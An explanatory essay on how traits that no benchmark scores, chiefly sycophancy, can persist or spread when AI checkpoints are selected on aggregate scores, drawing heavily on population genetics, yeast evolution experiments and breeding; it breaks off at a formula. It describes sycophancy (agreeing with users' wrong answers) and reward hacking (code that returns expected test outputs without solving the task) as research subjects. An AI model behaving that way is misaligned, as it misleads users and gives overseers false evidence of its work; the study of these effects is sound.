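# Trait hitchhiking: can unrewarded behaviours survive when AI models are chosen on aggregate scores?

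## Selection on scores: the background

Trait hitchhiking occurs when selection for one property in a population also changes another property that occurs together with it. The idea comes from population genetics, where a gene variant of no use to its carrier can become common because it sits beside a useful variant on the same chromosome. Breeders saw similar effects much earlier. Darwin wrote in 1869 that people who select for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal without meaning to, because of "the mysterious laws of correlation". Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use that remark as the motto for their study of language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They also cite Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959 and within a few generations had foxes with floppy ears, curled tails and spotted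 coats.

AI developers select too. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot and saves ten copies at different points in the training. The developer gives every copy the same tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and releases the one with the highest average score. That copy also flatters users more than the other nine do, agreeing more often when a user proposes a wrong answer. None of the tests measured flattery. Did choosing on the score keep the flattery in the product, and did it create any that was not already there? The case is plausible, since *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-language model released from a checkpoint that its developers knew had accepted a user's false claim about what it had said earlier.

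### Models, training and scores

A language model computes its answers from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A training run is a series of these steps, from a starting model to a stopping point, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, describe a run as a sequence of parameter configurations. The developer may keep the last configuration, or test them all on held-out data (examples not used in training) and keep the one that does best on some criterion.

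Chatbots are trained in several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other material, from post-training, which refines the model for its intended use. Reinforcement learning is a post-training method. The model produces outputs, a rule or a judge gives each output a number called the reward, and the training step makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automated check, such as whether a sum is right. Flattery can earn reward directly when people grade the answers, because they may like agreement, but an arithmetic check does not reward agreement itself.

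A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. An aggregate score combines many test results into one number, usually a weighted average, so gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another. With four equally weighted benchmarks, a checkpoint that gains eight points on one and loses four on another scores one point higher overall. Properties that no benchmark measures are not counted in the score. Some developers prefer several criteria to a single number. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for instance, aimed for a checkpoint that improved on specialist material and kept its general abilities within an expected range.

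A trait is any measurable property of a model or its outputs. Soubki and colleagues define this precisely with a scoring function, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much of the trait they show. The trait level is the average of these numbers over the prompts and the model's answers to them. For flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, the function can return 1 when the answer agrees with a user's wrong suggestion and 0 when it does not. The trait level is then the share of prompts on which the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. The trait levels of two checkpoints are comparable only if both answer the same prompts.

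### Variance, covariance and correlation

The following invented figures fill in the developer's ten checkpoints.

| Training step | Aggregate score (%) | Agrees with a user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 26 |
| 300 | 64 | 22 |
| 400 | 66 | 30 |
| 500 | 67 | 24 |
| 600 | 69 | 28 |
| 700 | 70 | 36 |
| 800 | 71 | 30 |
| 900 | 73 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 34 |

The mean score is 67 and the mean rate of flattery is 29. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, expresses how much the checkpoints differ among themselves; it is 15 for the scores and 36.2 for flattery. Covariance expresses whether two quantities depart from their means together. For *n* checkpoints with scores *x* and trait levels *y* it is

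$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y}),$$

where the bars mark the means. A checkpoint that lies above both means, or below both, adds a positive amount. One that lies above the first mean and below the second adds a negative amount. Step 900 stands 6 points above the mean score and 11 above the mean for flattery, so it adds 66. The ten products come to 192, and the covariance is 19.2.

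That figure would change if the developer recorded the scores as fractions instead of percentages. Correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

The correlation always lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.82. A value near zero means no straight line describes the relation, although a curved one may still exist.

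A high correlation does not show the cause. The values in both columns of the table rise for most of the run, so longer training may be raising each separately. A single change inside the model may be causing both increases. Or flattery may raise the score on one of the tests in a way the developer has not noticed.

Even so, we can answer part of the developer's question from these figures. Keeping the step 900 checkpoint and deleting the other nine changes no parameters. The checkpoint agreed with 40% of wrong answers both before and after it was chosen, so the choice didn't create its flattery, which came from the starting model or the training. The choice did affect what users receive, because a checkpoint picked at random from the ten would have agreed with 29% of wrong answers on average. Any further training from step 900 also starts at 40%.

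### What selection needs

Selection requires variation among candidates, a score or advantage on which they differ, and a way of copying that passes on what made the winners different. It can operate outside biology and without anyone intending its effects.

Each condition limits what can happen to an unscored trait. If all ten checkpoints flattered users equally, choosing among them could not change how flattering the released model was. If flattery varied but had no association with the score, the choice would raise or lower it only by chance. If copying were so unreliable that a flattering model's successors were no more flattering than the rest, a winner's high level of flattery would be gone a round later.

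AI development meets these conditions at three levels, with different candidates at each.

**Training updates.** In a reinforcement-learning run, the candidates are possible answers. In one common scheme, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward rule scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. This gain in probability takes the place of copying. Soubki and colleagues treat prompt-answer pairs as the members of a population, and an update as a change in each pair's frequency. Variation here means differences among the answers the model gives. If it never gives a flattering answer to a prompt, the update has no such answer to make more likely.

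*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how advanced systems might acquire their aims, instead treats the candidates for selection as "cognitive patterns" inside the network. These are computations that influence what the model does, and they gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Both descriptions can fit the same training run. Both also have to account for the fact that all of a model's answers come from one set of parameters, which has no close counterpart in a population of separate animals. An update that makes a correct answer to an arithmetic question more likely can also shift the answers to questions about medicine or travel, so a trait may change on prompts that were never rewarded.

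**The choice of a checkpoint or a run.** Here the candidates are whole models. *PragReST* (2026) saved a checkpoint at every reinforcement-learning step, tested each on the same held-out examples, and kept the most accurate one. It measured accuracy with the same judge that had supplied the training reward, so the final choice pushed in the same direction as the training updates. When the selection score differs from the reward, the choice and the updates can push in different directions. Developers may also train several runs with different settings or random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) and keep only the best run.

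The criterion used to rank finished checkpoints can also determine which checkpoints exist. Under early stopping, as Apicella and colleagues explain, the developer monitors the criterion during training and halts the run when the criterion has not improved for a set number of rounds. Developers do not always follow the ranking. *Paritok-4B* (2026) passed over the checkpoint with marginally the best aggregate results and chose the only one that passed all four of its tests on real workloads.

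Chance plays a larger part in such a choice than in a long series of updates, because only one candidate is chosen and the scores are estimates. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the task as a decision under finite information, in which a rule must pick one checkpoint from a completed run using a limited number of test examples. Two checkpoints of equal quality can change rank when the developer uses different test questions.

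**Repeated rounds.** According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this testing and retraining as a separate selection pressure that may oppose the training reward, because a behaviour that earns reward in training can still lead the developer to reject the model.

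The most important factor for an unscored trait is whether each round of training starts from the winner of the last. If the developer goes on training from step 900, the next ten checkpoints may scatter around 40% flattery instead of 29%, and one of them may reach 48%. Because each round produces new variation around the last winner, a series of rounds can raise a trait above the highest level in the first pool, which a single choice cannot do. Traits can also be inherited without copying parameters. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and can pick up the teacher's manner along with its skill. If each round starts from the same base model, the last winner's parameters pass nothing on, though the developer may well keep the training recipe that produced it.

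### Spreading, persisting and being sampled

A trait that nobody scored can end up in a released model in quite different ways, and telling them apart requires different kinds of evidence.

A trait spreads when its level rises over successive updates or rounds. The rise alone does not establish hitchhiking, since the trait may itself raise the score, or may be drifting upwards for reasons unconnected with selection. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker broadly, as any trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose level changes as training redistributes probability. This includes traits that help to increase the reward although no one asked for them. In the narrower, genetic sense, a hitchhiker spreads because of what it occurs with and contributes nothing itself. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove flattery. If flattery raises the score on some test,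 the developer needs to fix the test. If flattery only accompanies the skill that raises the score, a checkpoint with the skill but without the flattery would score just as well.

A trait can survive selection without hitchhiking. If the starting model already agreed with 30% of wrong answers and all ten checkpoints stay within a percentage point of that figure, flattery varies too little for selection on the score to have much effect on it, so it survives by default. Hitchhiking is involved if flattery lowers the score on one benchmark by a few points but survives round after round because the most flattering checkpoints are also the best at programming and gain more on the other tests than they lose on that one. To recognise hitchhiking, a researcher has to know what would have happened to the trait if it had not been associated with programming skill.

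A trait is merely sampled when the chosen checkpoint has it by chance. The developer in the example has one run and one winner, and the run's ten checkpoints are not independent, since each was trained from the one before. A better test would repeat the procedure with many runs, pick the top scorer from each, and compare the winners' average flattery with the average over all the checkpoints. If the winners are no more flattering than the rest, the 40% at step 900 was luck. Users would still encounter the flattery, and it would carry over to the next round if that round started from the same checkpoint.

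Measurement error can produce the same appearance. If the developer estimated flattery from only 50 prompts, the 40% reading at step 900 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about seven percentage points, so the model may be no more flattering than it was at step 700, when the reading was 36%. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about one point.

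## Genetic hitchhiking: when a linked gene spreads

Predicting whether a useless gene variant will spread alongside a useful one requires knowing how often reproduction separates the two, how much the useful variant helps its carriers, and how large the population is. Barton (2000) writes in *Genetic hitchhiking* that selection on one or more genes inevitably disturbs others, including those with no direct effect on fitness (the number of descendants a carrier leaves, relative to the rest of the population). The size and duration of the disturbance depend on two properties with confusingly similar names.

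### Linkage and linkage disequilibrium

A chromosome is a long DNA molecule that holds many genes in a fixed order. Most animals and plants have chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. When an organism makes gametes (eggs or sperm), the two chromosomes in each pair exchange stretches of DNA, so a gamete can combine variants that came from different parents. This reshuffling is called recombination. The recombination rate *r* between two genes is the probability that a gamete carries a variant of one gene from one of the organism's parents and a variant of the other gene from the other parent. It ranges from 0, for genes that never separate, to 0.5, for genes on different chromosomes. Here, *r* always means the recombination rate, not the correlation coefficient.

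Linkage means that *r* is below 0.5. It describes where genes lie, and implies nothing about which variants occur together in a population. That is the job of linkage disequilibrium, a statistical association between variants. For a variant *A* of one gene and a variant *B* of another,

$$D=p(AB)-p(A)\,p(B),$$

where *p*(*A*) and *p*(*B*) are the shares of gametes with each variant and *p*(*AB*) is the share with both. *D* is the covariance of the previous section, calculated on gametes that score 1 for having a variant and 0 for lacking it. If the two variants are independent, *D* is zero.

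Take 1,000 gametes, with *a* and *b* as the alternative variants:

| | *B* | *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| *a* | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If *A* and *B* were independent, they would occur together in 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of the gametes. They occur together in 24%, so *D* is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12.

Recombination erodes this association. In a large population that mates at random, with no selection, a fraction 1 − *r* of the next generation's gametes keep an existing combination. The remaining fraction *r* join two variants drawn independently from the population. Hence

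$$p'(AB)=(1-r)\,p(AB)+r\,p(A)\,p(B).$$

Subtracting *p*(*A*)*p*(*B*) from both sides gives *D*′ = (1 − *r*)*D*, so after *t* generations the association is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> times its initial value. With *r* = 0.01, *D* falls from 0.12 to 0.1188 in one generation and takes about 69 generations to halve. If the genes are on different chromosomes, *D* halves every generation and is close to 0.0001 after ten.

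Linkage and association can each occur without the other. Suppose two isolated populations of equal size merge, and every member of one has both *A* and *B* while no member of the other has either. The variants are then associated in the merged population (*D* = 0.25), even if the genes lie on different chromosomes. Two genes with *r* = 0.01 remain linked for as long as they keep their places on the chromosome, but a thousand generations of random mating remove almost all of any association between their variants.

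Selection can change a neutral variant's frequency only through the association. Suppose *B* makes its carriers leave 5% more copies and *A* has no effect. The 400 gametes with *B* then count as 420, out of a new total of 1,020. The gametes with *A* come to 240 × 1.05 + 60 = 312, which is 30.6% of the total, up from 30%. Had *A* and *B* been independent, *A* would have stayed at exactly 30%. For a growth advantage *s* the change in one generation, before recombination, is

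$$\Delta p(A)=\frac{s\,D}{1+s\,p(B)}.$$

Tight linkage adds nothing to this first step. It matters afterwards, because it preserves *D* and lets the small gains accumulate.

### A selective sweep

The association is strongest when a beneficial variant is new. A mutation arises on one chromosome in one individual, so at first every copy of it comes with the variants that chromosome already had at other genes. If the mutation spreads to the whole population, geneticists say it has become fixed and call its rise a selective sweep.

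Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how a sweep affects neighbouring genes. They wanted to explain why surveys of enzymes were finding similar amounts of genetic variation in species after species. If most of the variants were neutral and disappeared only by chance, large populations should have kept far more of them than small ones. Sweeps could explain why they had not, because each sweep replaces a mixture of neighbouring variants with whichever happened to lie beside the favourable gene. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that raising the population size from 10,000 to 100 million makes neutral variation last about 10,000 times as long if chance alone removes it, but only about four times as long if sweeps remove it too.

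They called this "a last ditch attempt to save the neutral mutation theory", and judged it partially successful. The estimate depends on how often beneficial mutations sweep through a population, which they considered the most uncertain part of their work. The mechanics of a single sweep are more certain. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, counts the paper among Maynard Smith's seminal contributions to the field.

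### How tight the linkage must be

Let *s* be the growth advantage of the beneficial variant *B*, so that each copy leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one left by its rival. A population of *N* individuals with paired chromosomes has 2*N* copies of each gene, and a new mutation therefore starts at a frequency of 1/(2*N*). For small *s*, the frequency *p* of *B* rises according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=s\,p\,(1-p).$$

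Now take one copy of *B* from the end of the sweep and trace its ancestry back to the original mutant. In each generation recombination has a chance *r* of giving it a new neighbour. The exchange matters only if the other chromosome lacks *B*, which has probability 1 − *p*, because the chromosomes that have *B* mostly have the same neighbour too. The neighbour therefore detaches at a rate of *r*(1 − *p*) per generation, and the chance that it stays attached throughout is

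$$P=\exp\!\left(-r\int(1-p)\,dt\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{r}{s}\int_{1/2N}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{r\ln(2N)}{s}\right).$$

The middle step replaces *dt* with *dp*/[*s p*(1 − *p*)], which cancels the factor 1 − *p*.

For very small *r*, Maynard Smith and Haigh approximated the chance of detachment as *r* ln(2*N*)/*s*. This approximation is inaccurate when the chance is large. For a variant with a 1% advantage that starts at a frequency of one in a million, and a neighbour at *r* = 0.0005, it gives 0.69, while their exact calculation gives 0.498 and the exponential form gives 0.499. Both treatments leave out the risk that a rare mutation dies out by chance in its first generations. Mutations that survive tend to have spread unusually fast at the start, so the true chance of staying attached is slightly higher.

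Papers define *s* differently, so their exponents can differ by a factor of two. Here *s* is the advantage of a single copy. For organisms with paired chromosomes, Maynard Smith and Haigh let *s* be the advantage of an individual with two copies. If one copy gives half that benefit, the exponent becomes 2*r* ln(2*N*)/*s*. With *N* = 10,000, *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.005, the chance of staying attached is 37% under the first definition and 14% under the second.

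These figures use the single-copy definition with *N* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.05, so ln(2*N*) is about 9.9. The last column is for a neutral neighbour that 20% of chromosomes had before the sweep, including the one on which the mutation arose. Copies of *B* that lose their original neighbour pick up a random replacement, which is the same variant 20% of the time.

| Recombination rate *r* | Chance of staying attached | Neighbour's frequency after the sweep |
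|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 20% |

How tight linkage must be for hitchhiking therefore depends on the strength of selection. The sweep in the table takes about 400 generations, and recombination separates *B* from its neighbours mainly in the first half, while chromosomes without *B* are still plentiful. Doubling the advantage halves the time available for this, so a neighbour with twice the recombination rate has the same chance of staying attached. At *r* = 0.005, that chance is under 1% if the beneficial variant has a 1% advantage, and 78% if it has a 20% advantage. Population size matters much less because its effect is logarithmic. Raising *N* from 10,000 to a million lowers the 37% chance in the table only to 23%.

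The affected stretch of chromosome is ordinarily short. Maynard Smith and Haigh considered a beneficial mutation that starts at a frequency of one in a million and gives individuals with two copies a 10% advantage. They found that its spread could cut a rival variant at a neighbouring site to a tenth of its former frequency only if the recombination rate between the two sites, *r*, was no more than 0.00036.

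The rival is even less likely to disappear altogether. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated the chance at roughly exp(−*Nr*), for a rival that weaker selection would otherwise keep in the population. This estimate does not depend on the strength of selection on *B*, because two effects cancel. A faster sweep leaves less time for recombination to move the rival onto a chromosome with *B*, but makes each copy that does move more likely to survive. With *N* = 10,000 and *r* = 0.0005, the chance is below 1%, so the hitchhiker usually becomes very common without becoming universal. In simulated populations of 200, where *B* had a 10% advantage, the rival disappeared in 7 of 17 completed sweeps at *r* = 0.01 and in none of 13 at *r* = 0.05.

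These calculations all begin after the mutation has occurred, when we know which variant it arose beside. Before that, a neutral variant has no tendency to rise. The variant that starts at 20% has a 20% chance of lying beside the new mutation. With *r* at 0.0005, it ends at 92% if it does and about 2% if it does not. The average, weighted by these chances, is still 20%. *Genetic Draft, Selective Interference, and Population Genetics of Rapid Adaptation* (Neher, 2013) reviews these random rises and falls, which geneticists call genetic draft.

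Hitchhiking alone can therefore explain a neutral trait that becomes common in one population and rare in the next. If the trait rises in nearly every independent population, something must be repeatedly pairing it with the beneficial trait, or a single gene may be producing both (pleiotropy).

### Harmful hitchhikers

A variant that harms its carriers can spread in the same way. Suppose *B* raises its carriers' fitness by 5% and its neighbour *A* lowers it by 2%. Without recombination, selection can act only on the pair, which has a net advantage of 3%. If the pair survives the first generations, it will spread until both variants are fixed. If the harm from *A* exceeded the benefit from *B*, the population would lose both.

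Even when the pair can still spread, the harmful mutation makes it less likely to do so. A new variant with a small growth advantage *k* has a probability of about 2*k* of surviving the early period when it could be lost by chance, so *B* would have a 10% chance alone but has a 6% chance with the harmful neighbour. Harmful mutations therefore need to be linked to strongly beneficial ones to hitchhike, and some beneficial mutations never spread because they arose next to harmful ones.

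With recombination the harmful variant may rise and then disappear. While the pair spreads, exchanges with ordinary chromosomes produce copies of *B* without *A*. These clean copies have the full 5% advantage and outgrow the pair. For a benefit *s* and a cost *d*, the number of clean copies that arise during the sweep is about

$$\frac{2Nr}{s-d}.$$

In a population of *N* = 10,000 with a recombination rate of *r* = 0.0005, about 330 recombinants carrying the beneficial gene without the harmful variant should arise as the linked pair spreads. Each has roughly a 7% chance of escaping early loss, so about 20 should establish themselves, and the harmful variant will almost certainly disappear eventually. Its decline can be slow. If the recombinants have a 2% fitness advantage over the linked pair, the pair takes about 220 generations to fall from 90% of the population to 10%.

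If *r* is one in a million, fewer than one clean copy arises on average and the chance that any establishes itself is about 5%, so the harmful variant will probably become fixed. Once it is fixed, recombination cannot remove it, because no chromosome still carries the harmless version. Only a new mutation can then reverse the damage or compensate for it.

Linkage is most extreme in organisms that reproduce by division. If they exchange no genetic material, the entire genome can be considered completely linked, according to *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?*, a review of selection experiments. Every mutation in a successful cell can then hitchhike, wherever it is on the chromosome. A saved checkpoint resembles such a cell because a developer who copies it copies all its parameters together.

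### Interference and background selection

Linkage also hinders useful variants. Suppose two beneficial mutations arise at about the same time on different copies of a chromosome. Recombination can bring them together in one descendant. Without it, their lineages compete, and one mutation disappears despite its benefit unless it arises again in the lineage that prevails. Bill Hill and Alan Robertson described in 1966 how selection on one gene makes selection on linked genes less efficient. Geneticists call this Hill–Robertson interference, or clonal interference in asexual organisms.

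*The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* calculates how much sweeps at linked genes lower a weakly beneficial variant's chance of becoming fixed. Without recombination, that chance falls to the same order as for a variant with no benefit when the number of sweeps per generation exceeds the variant's own growth advantage. For an advantage of 1%, this means more than one sweep every 100 generations. A trait's absence from the winners is therefore poor evidence that it was useless.

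Background selection is the counterpart of hitchhiking for harmful mutations. When selection removes a chromosome with a harmful mutation, it also removes the neutral variants on that chromosome. Sweeps and background selection both reduce variation in neighbouring genes, so an unusually uniform stretch of DNA is not enough evidence that a beneficial variant once swept through it.

### Hitchhikers in evolving yeast

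Biologists can watch these processes in the laboratory from a known starting point. In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) followed asexual baker's yeast for 1,000 generations in a rich growth medium. Fourteen populations had about a million cells each, and 26 had about 100,000. The researchers sequenced DNA from each whole population at 12 time points, roughly every 80 generations, and tracked every mutation that reached a frequency of about 10%.

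They found 1,020 mutations, of which 253 became fixed. Most spread in groups, which the researchers call cohorts. Mutations in a cohort were in functionally unrelated genes, but they appeared together and rose or fell together. The team chose the 40 populations from the roughly 600 in the original experiment because it had already followed a genetic marker above a frequency of 10% in them, so they were not a random sample. The counts also leave out the many mutations that never became common enough to detect. They therefore describe what accompanies successful lineages, which is the question here, but not what happens to an average new mutation.

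To find the mutations responsible for the success, Lang and colleagues looked for genes that had mutated repeatedly in separate populations. They found 24 genes with three or more mutations, where chance alone would have produced about two. Mutations that altered the proteins of these genes had a clear but far from decisive advantage, becoming fixed in 37% of cases, against 23% for other protein-altering mutations.

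Whether a mutation took over depended as much on the other mutations in its lineage as on its own effect. Lang and colleagues measured how fast each mutation first increased, which reflects both its own effect and that of the cell lineage in which it arose. Among mutations with the same initial rate, useless ones were as likely to become fixed as beneficial ones. In one population, a mutation in a gene called *SPC3* began to spread within 300 generations, then lost ground to a cohort with mutations in two of the repeatedly mutated genes. It recovered when its own lineage gained a mutation in another such gene, and after one more it took over the population and drove the rival cohort extinct.

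Several mutations in a cohort may be beneficial, so a mutation that spreads with a cohort is not necessarily a hitchhiker. Sequencing alone could not distinguish the two kinds, so Lang and colleagues used a cross to compare each mutation's effect with and without the others. They chose a population in which three mutations had become fixed or nearly so, and whose cells had gained a growth advantage of 4.3% over the ancestor. They crossed three evolved cells with the ancestor and obtained 80 offspring with different combinations of the mutations. Offspring with the mutations in *GAS1* or *STE12* grew faster. The mutation in *ELO1* made no difference by itself or in combination, so it had reached fixation purely as a hitchhiker.

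In *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017) extended this test to 116 mutations from 11 evolved lineages. They crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor to produce thousands of spores, each with a random subset of the mutations, then grew the mixture and sequenced it over time. A beneficial mutation should become more common at a rate proportional to its effect, regardless of which other mutations its carriers have. A passenger mutation should stay at the same frequency, because the crosses have separated it from the beneficial ones.

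About 20% of the mutations were drivers, meaning that they caused the growth advantage. Nearly 80% had no detectable effect, and fewer than 1% were harmful. The 116 mutations belonged to 31 cohorts, and Buskirk and colleagues could not identify a driver in a third of the cohorts. Some drivers may have had effects too weak to measure. Others may work only in combination. The team found that mutations in *HSL7* and *KEL1* each did little alone but together improved growth by more than the sum of their separate effects. A test that averages over many genetic backgrounds can make such a mutation look like a passenger.

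The share of passengers also depends on how fast mutations accumulate. *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity*, a yeast study using similar crosses, began with a strain that acquires roughly one mutation per cell division. Its twelve evolved clones had 1,521 mutations in total, and the crosses identified 80 of them, about 5%, as probable causes of the improvement. The beneficial mutations were accompanied by far more passengers, which selection could not remove.

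Few of these passengers were measurably harmful, but many of the 80% with no detectable effect in the earlier crosses may have done harm too slight for that method to detect. In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) measured the growth of 70 yeast strains descended from lines that had accumulated mutations for 2,000 generations, largely shielded from selection. They used time-lapse microscopy of very small colonies, which detects smaller differences than measuring a whole culture. The mutations' effects on growth were overwhelmingly negative and mostly tiny, but common enough that Plavskin and colleagues suggest harmful hitchhikers may significantly burden evolving lineages.

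Recombination can separate harmful mutations from the beneficial ones they spread with. In yeast that evolved for about 1,000 generations, clearly harmful mutations became fixed in populations that reproduced only asexually. In otherwise similar populations that mated every 90 generations, groups of mutations that had been spreading together broke up, fewer mutations became fixed, and none of the fixed ones proved harmful in the lineage where it had spread. One of them, in the gene *MET2*, slowed growth when researchers put it into the ancestral strain, but it was beneficial in combination with the other mutations in the evolved strain.

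## Carried along or selected for itself

The yeast crosses distinguished driver mutations from passengers by separating each mutation from those that accompanied it. Milk yield, tail length and flattery are harder to separate from the traits that accompany them. A trait that becomes more common under selection may have helped its carriers, accompanied something that helped them, or spread by chance. Each explanation predicts a different result when somebody tries to remove the trait.

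### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, for whatever reason. Only the definition of "selection for" mentions a cause, as Sober points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008).

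His illustration, from the 1984 chapter *Force and disposition in evolutionary theory*, is a toy that belonged to his young son. A closed cylinder holds balls of different sizes and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When someone shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom and the larger ones stop at higher levels. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black. Shaking therefore selects black balls as well as small ones, but it selects only *for* smallness.

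We could confirm this by repainting the balls. A small black ball painted pink would still fall to the bottom, and a large ball painted black would stay near the top. The same test, called the intervention test, works for any selection process. We change the trait, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, doubted that the distinction applied in biology. He argued that if two traits always occur together, only a conscious chooser or a general law about fitness could make it true that selection favoured one and not the other, and nature has neither. He accepted that the toy, which in his version has round holes and round red marbles, sorts by shape and not by colour, because a round green marble would also have gone through. But he attributed this to how that particular machine works. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms too. For example,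 an insecticide kills the insects that lack resistance to it, whatever other traits the resistant ones share.

Fodor was right that no trait is good everywhere, since big and small animals both flourish. Sober answers that any claim about selection for a trait has to specify the environment, in which he includes the organism's other traits. The result of an intervention test likewise applies only to the environment tested, so a trait that raises one score may have no effect on another.

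Predicting what will spread is possible without knowing what selection is for. The covariance between trait and score is enough.

### Four processes that resemble hitchhiking

Hitchhiking in the strict, genetic sense also requires that the trait could in principle be separated from the selected trait it accompanies. Four other processes can produce a similar rise in a trait's frequency.

| Process | Is the trait associated with the score? | Does the trait itself raise the score? | Can the two traits be separated? |
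|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pleiotropy | Yes | No | Only by changing their shared cause |
| Direct selection | Usually | Yes | The trait is itself selected |
| Reward hacking | Usually | Yes, through a flaw in the scoring | The trait is itself selected |
| Random drift | Only by chance | No | There is no selected partner |

**Pleiotropy** is the hardest to distinguish from hitchhiking. *From Toys to Games*, a critique of the idea that natural selection works like a filter, uses Sober's toy to explain how two traits can evolve in parallel when only one is selected for its effects. Suppose the black dye shrinks the plastic. Painting a finished ball would still show that colour makes no difference to where it lands, but no factory using that dye could make a large black ball. The intervention test has the same result for pleiotropy as for hitchhiking, so a researcher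 also has to try to produce one trait without the other. In a chatbot, a general tendency to rely on what the user has written could make it both use supplied documents well and agree with wrong answers. Training it not to agree with wrong answers might then make it worse at using documents.

**Direct selection** needs no partner. Flattery that earns reward because human graders like it is an example.

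**Reward hacking** means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A coding model that writes a program to return the answers the tests expect, without solving the problem, is rewarded for that behaviour itself. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking by saying that the reward need not explicitly target a hitchhiking trait. But no developer explicitly targets cheating on the tests either, so this criterion does not separate the two. The intervention test does, because removing the cheating lowers the score, while removing a strict hitchhiker would not. Soubki and colleagues did build a strict hitchhiker in one simulation, a trait that accompanies high-quality answers but has no effect on the reward.

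**Random drift** changes a trait's level through chance differences in which candidates leave successors. Like a hitchhiking trait, a drifting trait can rise in one population and fall in the next, but its rise or fall doesn't depend on a linked trait being selected.

### The widowbird's tail

Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, which Soubki and colleagues use to illustrate hitchhiking. In their account, the long tail accompanies fitness without causing it, and artificially lengthening a bird's tail would not give it more surviving descendants, but the experiment they cite is evidence against this.

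Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, changed the tail lengths of wild males in Kenya. Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, interviewed Andersson about the method. Andersson cut the males' tail feathers and, to lengthen some tails, superglued on extra length. Andersson originally planned to compare these birds with males that had only received coloured rings, but added a second control for the operation because the cutting and gluing might itself affect the birds.

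Female widowbirds nest in the male's territory, so Andersson searched the grass once a week and counted the nests. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the males did not differ significantly in mating success before Andersson altered their tails. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that the long tail persists because it helps males compete with each other.

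The tail therefore passes the intervention test. It was selected for, through females' choice of mates, so it is a poor example of a hitchhiker. Soubki and colleagues could object that Andersson counted nests, not surviving descendants. He had no DNA tests to show which males had fathered the young, and a nest count does not show how many young reached adulthood. But the tail would have no effect on descendants only if the extra nests produced no extra surviving offspring, and nothing in the experiment suggests that.

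Andersson's experiment could not address why females prefer long tails. Long tails may indicate a healthy male. Or the preference may reinforce itself, as the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed. A female who prefers long tails tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who share her preference, so genes for the preference become associated with genes for the tail and spread with them. If Fisher's explanation is right, the preference hitchhikes on selection for the tail.

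To apply the second control to AI, a developer could retrain the step 900 checkpoint until it stopped agreeing with wrong answers, then run the benchmarks again. Any retraining may change the score, so the developer would also need a copy retrained for just as long on neutral material. If the two copies score the same, flattery was contributing nothing to the score. If the less flattering copy scores lower, flattery may have been raising the score, or the retraining may have damaged something that flattery and a useful skill both depend on.

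### Correlated response

Breeders have long had to deal with traits they did not select. The average US Holstein cow gave about 6,300 kg of milk per lactation in 1960 and 11,800 kg in 2000, and more than half of the gain was genetic, according to *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (Kadri, Sahana and colleagues, 2014). Between 1970 and 2000, the inseminations needed per pregnancy rose from 1.8 to 3.0.

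When breeders select on a trait *x*, the expected change in another trait *y* after one generation is the correlated response:

$$CR=i\,h_x\,h_y\,r_g\,\sigma_y.$$

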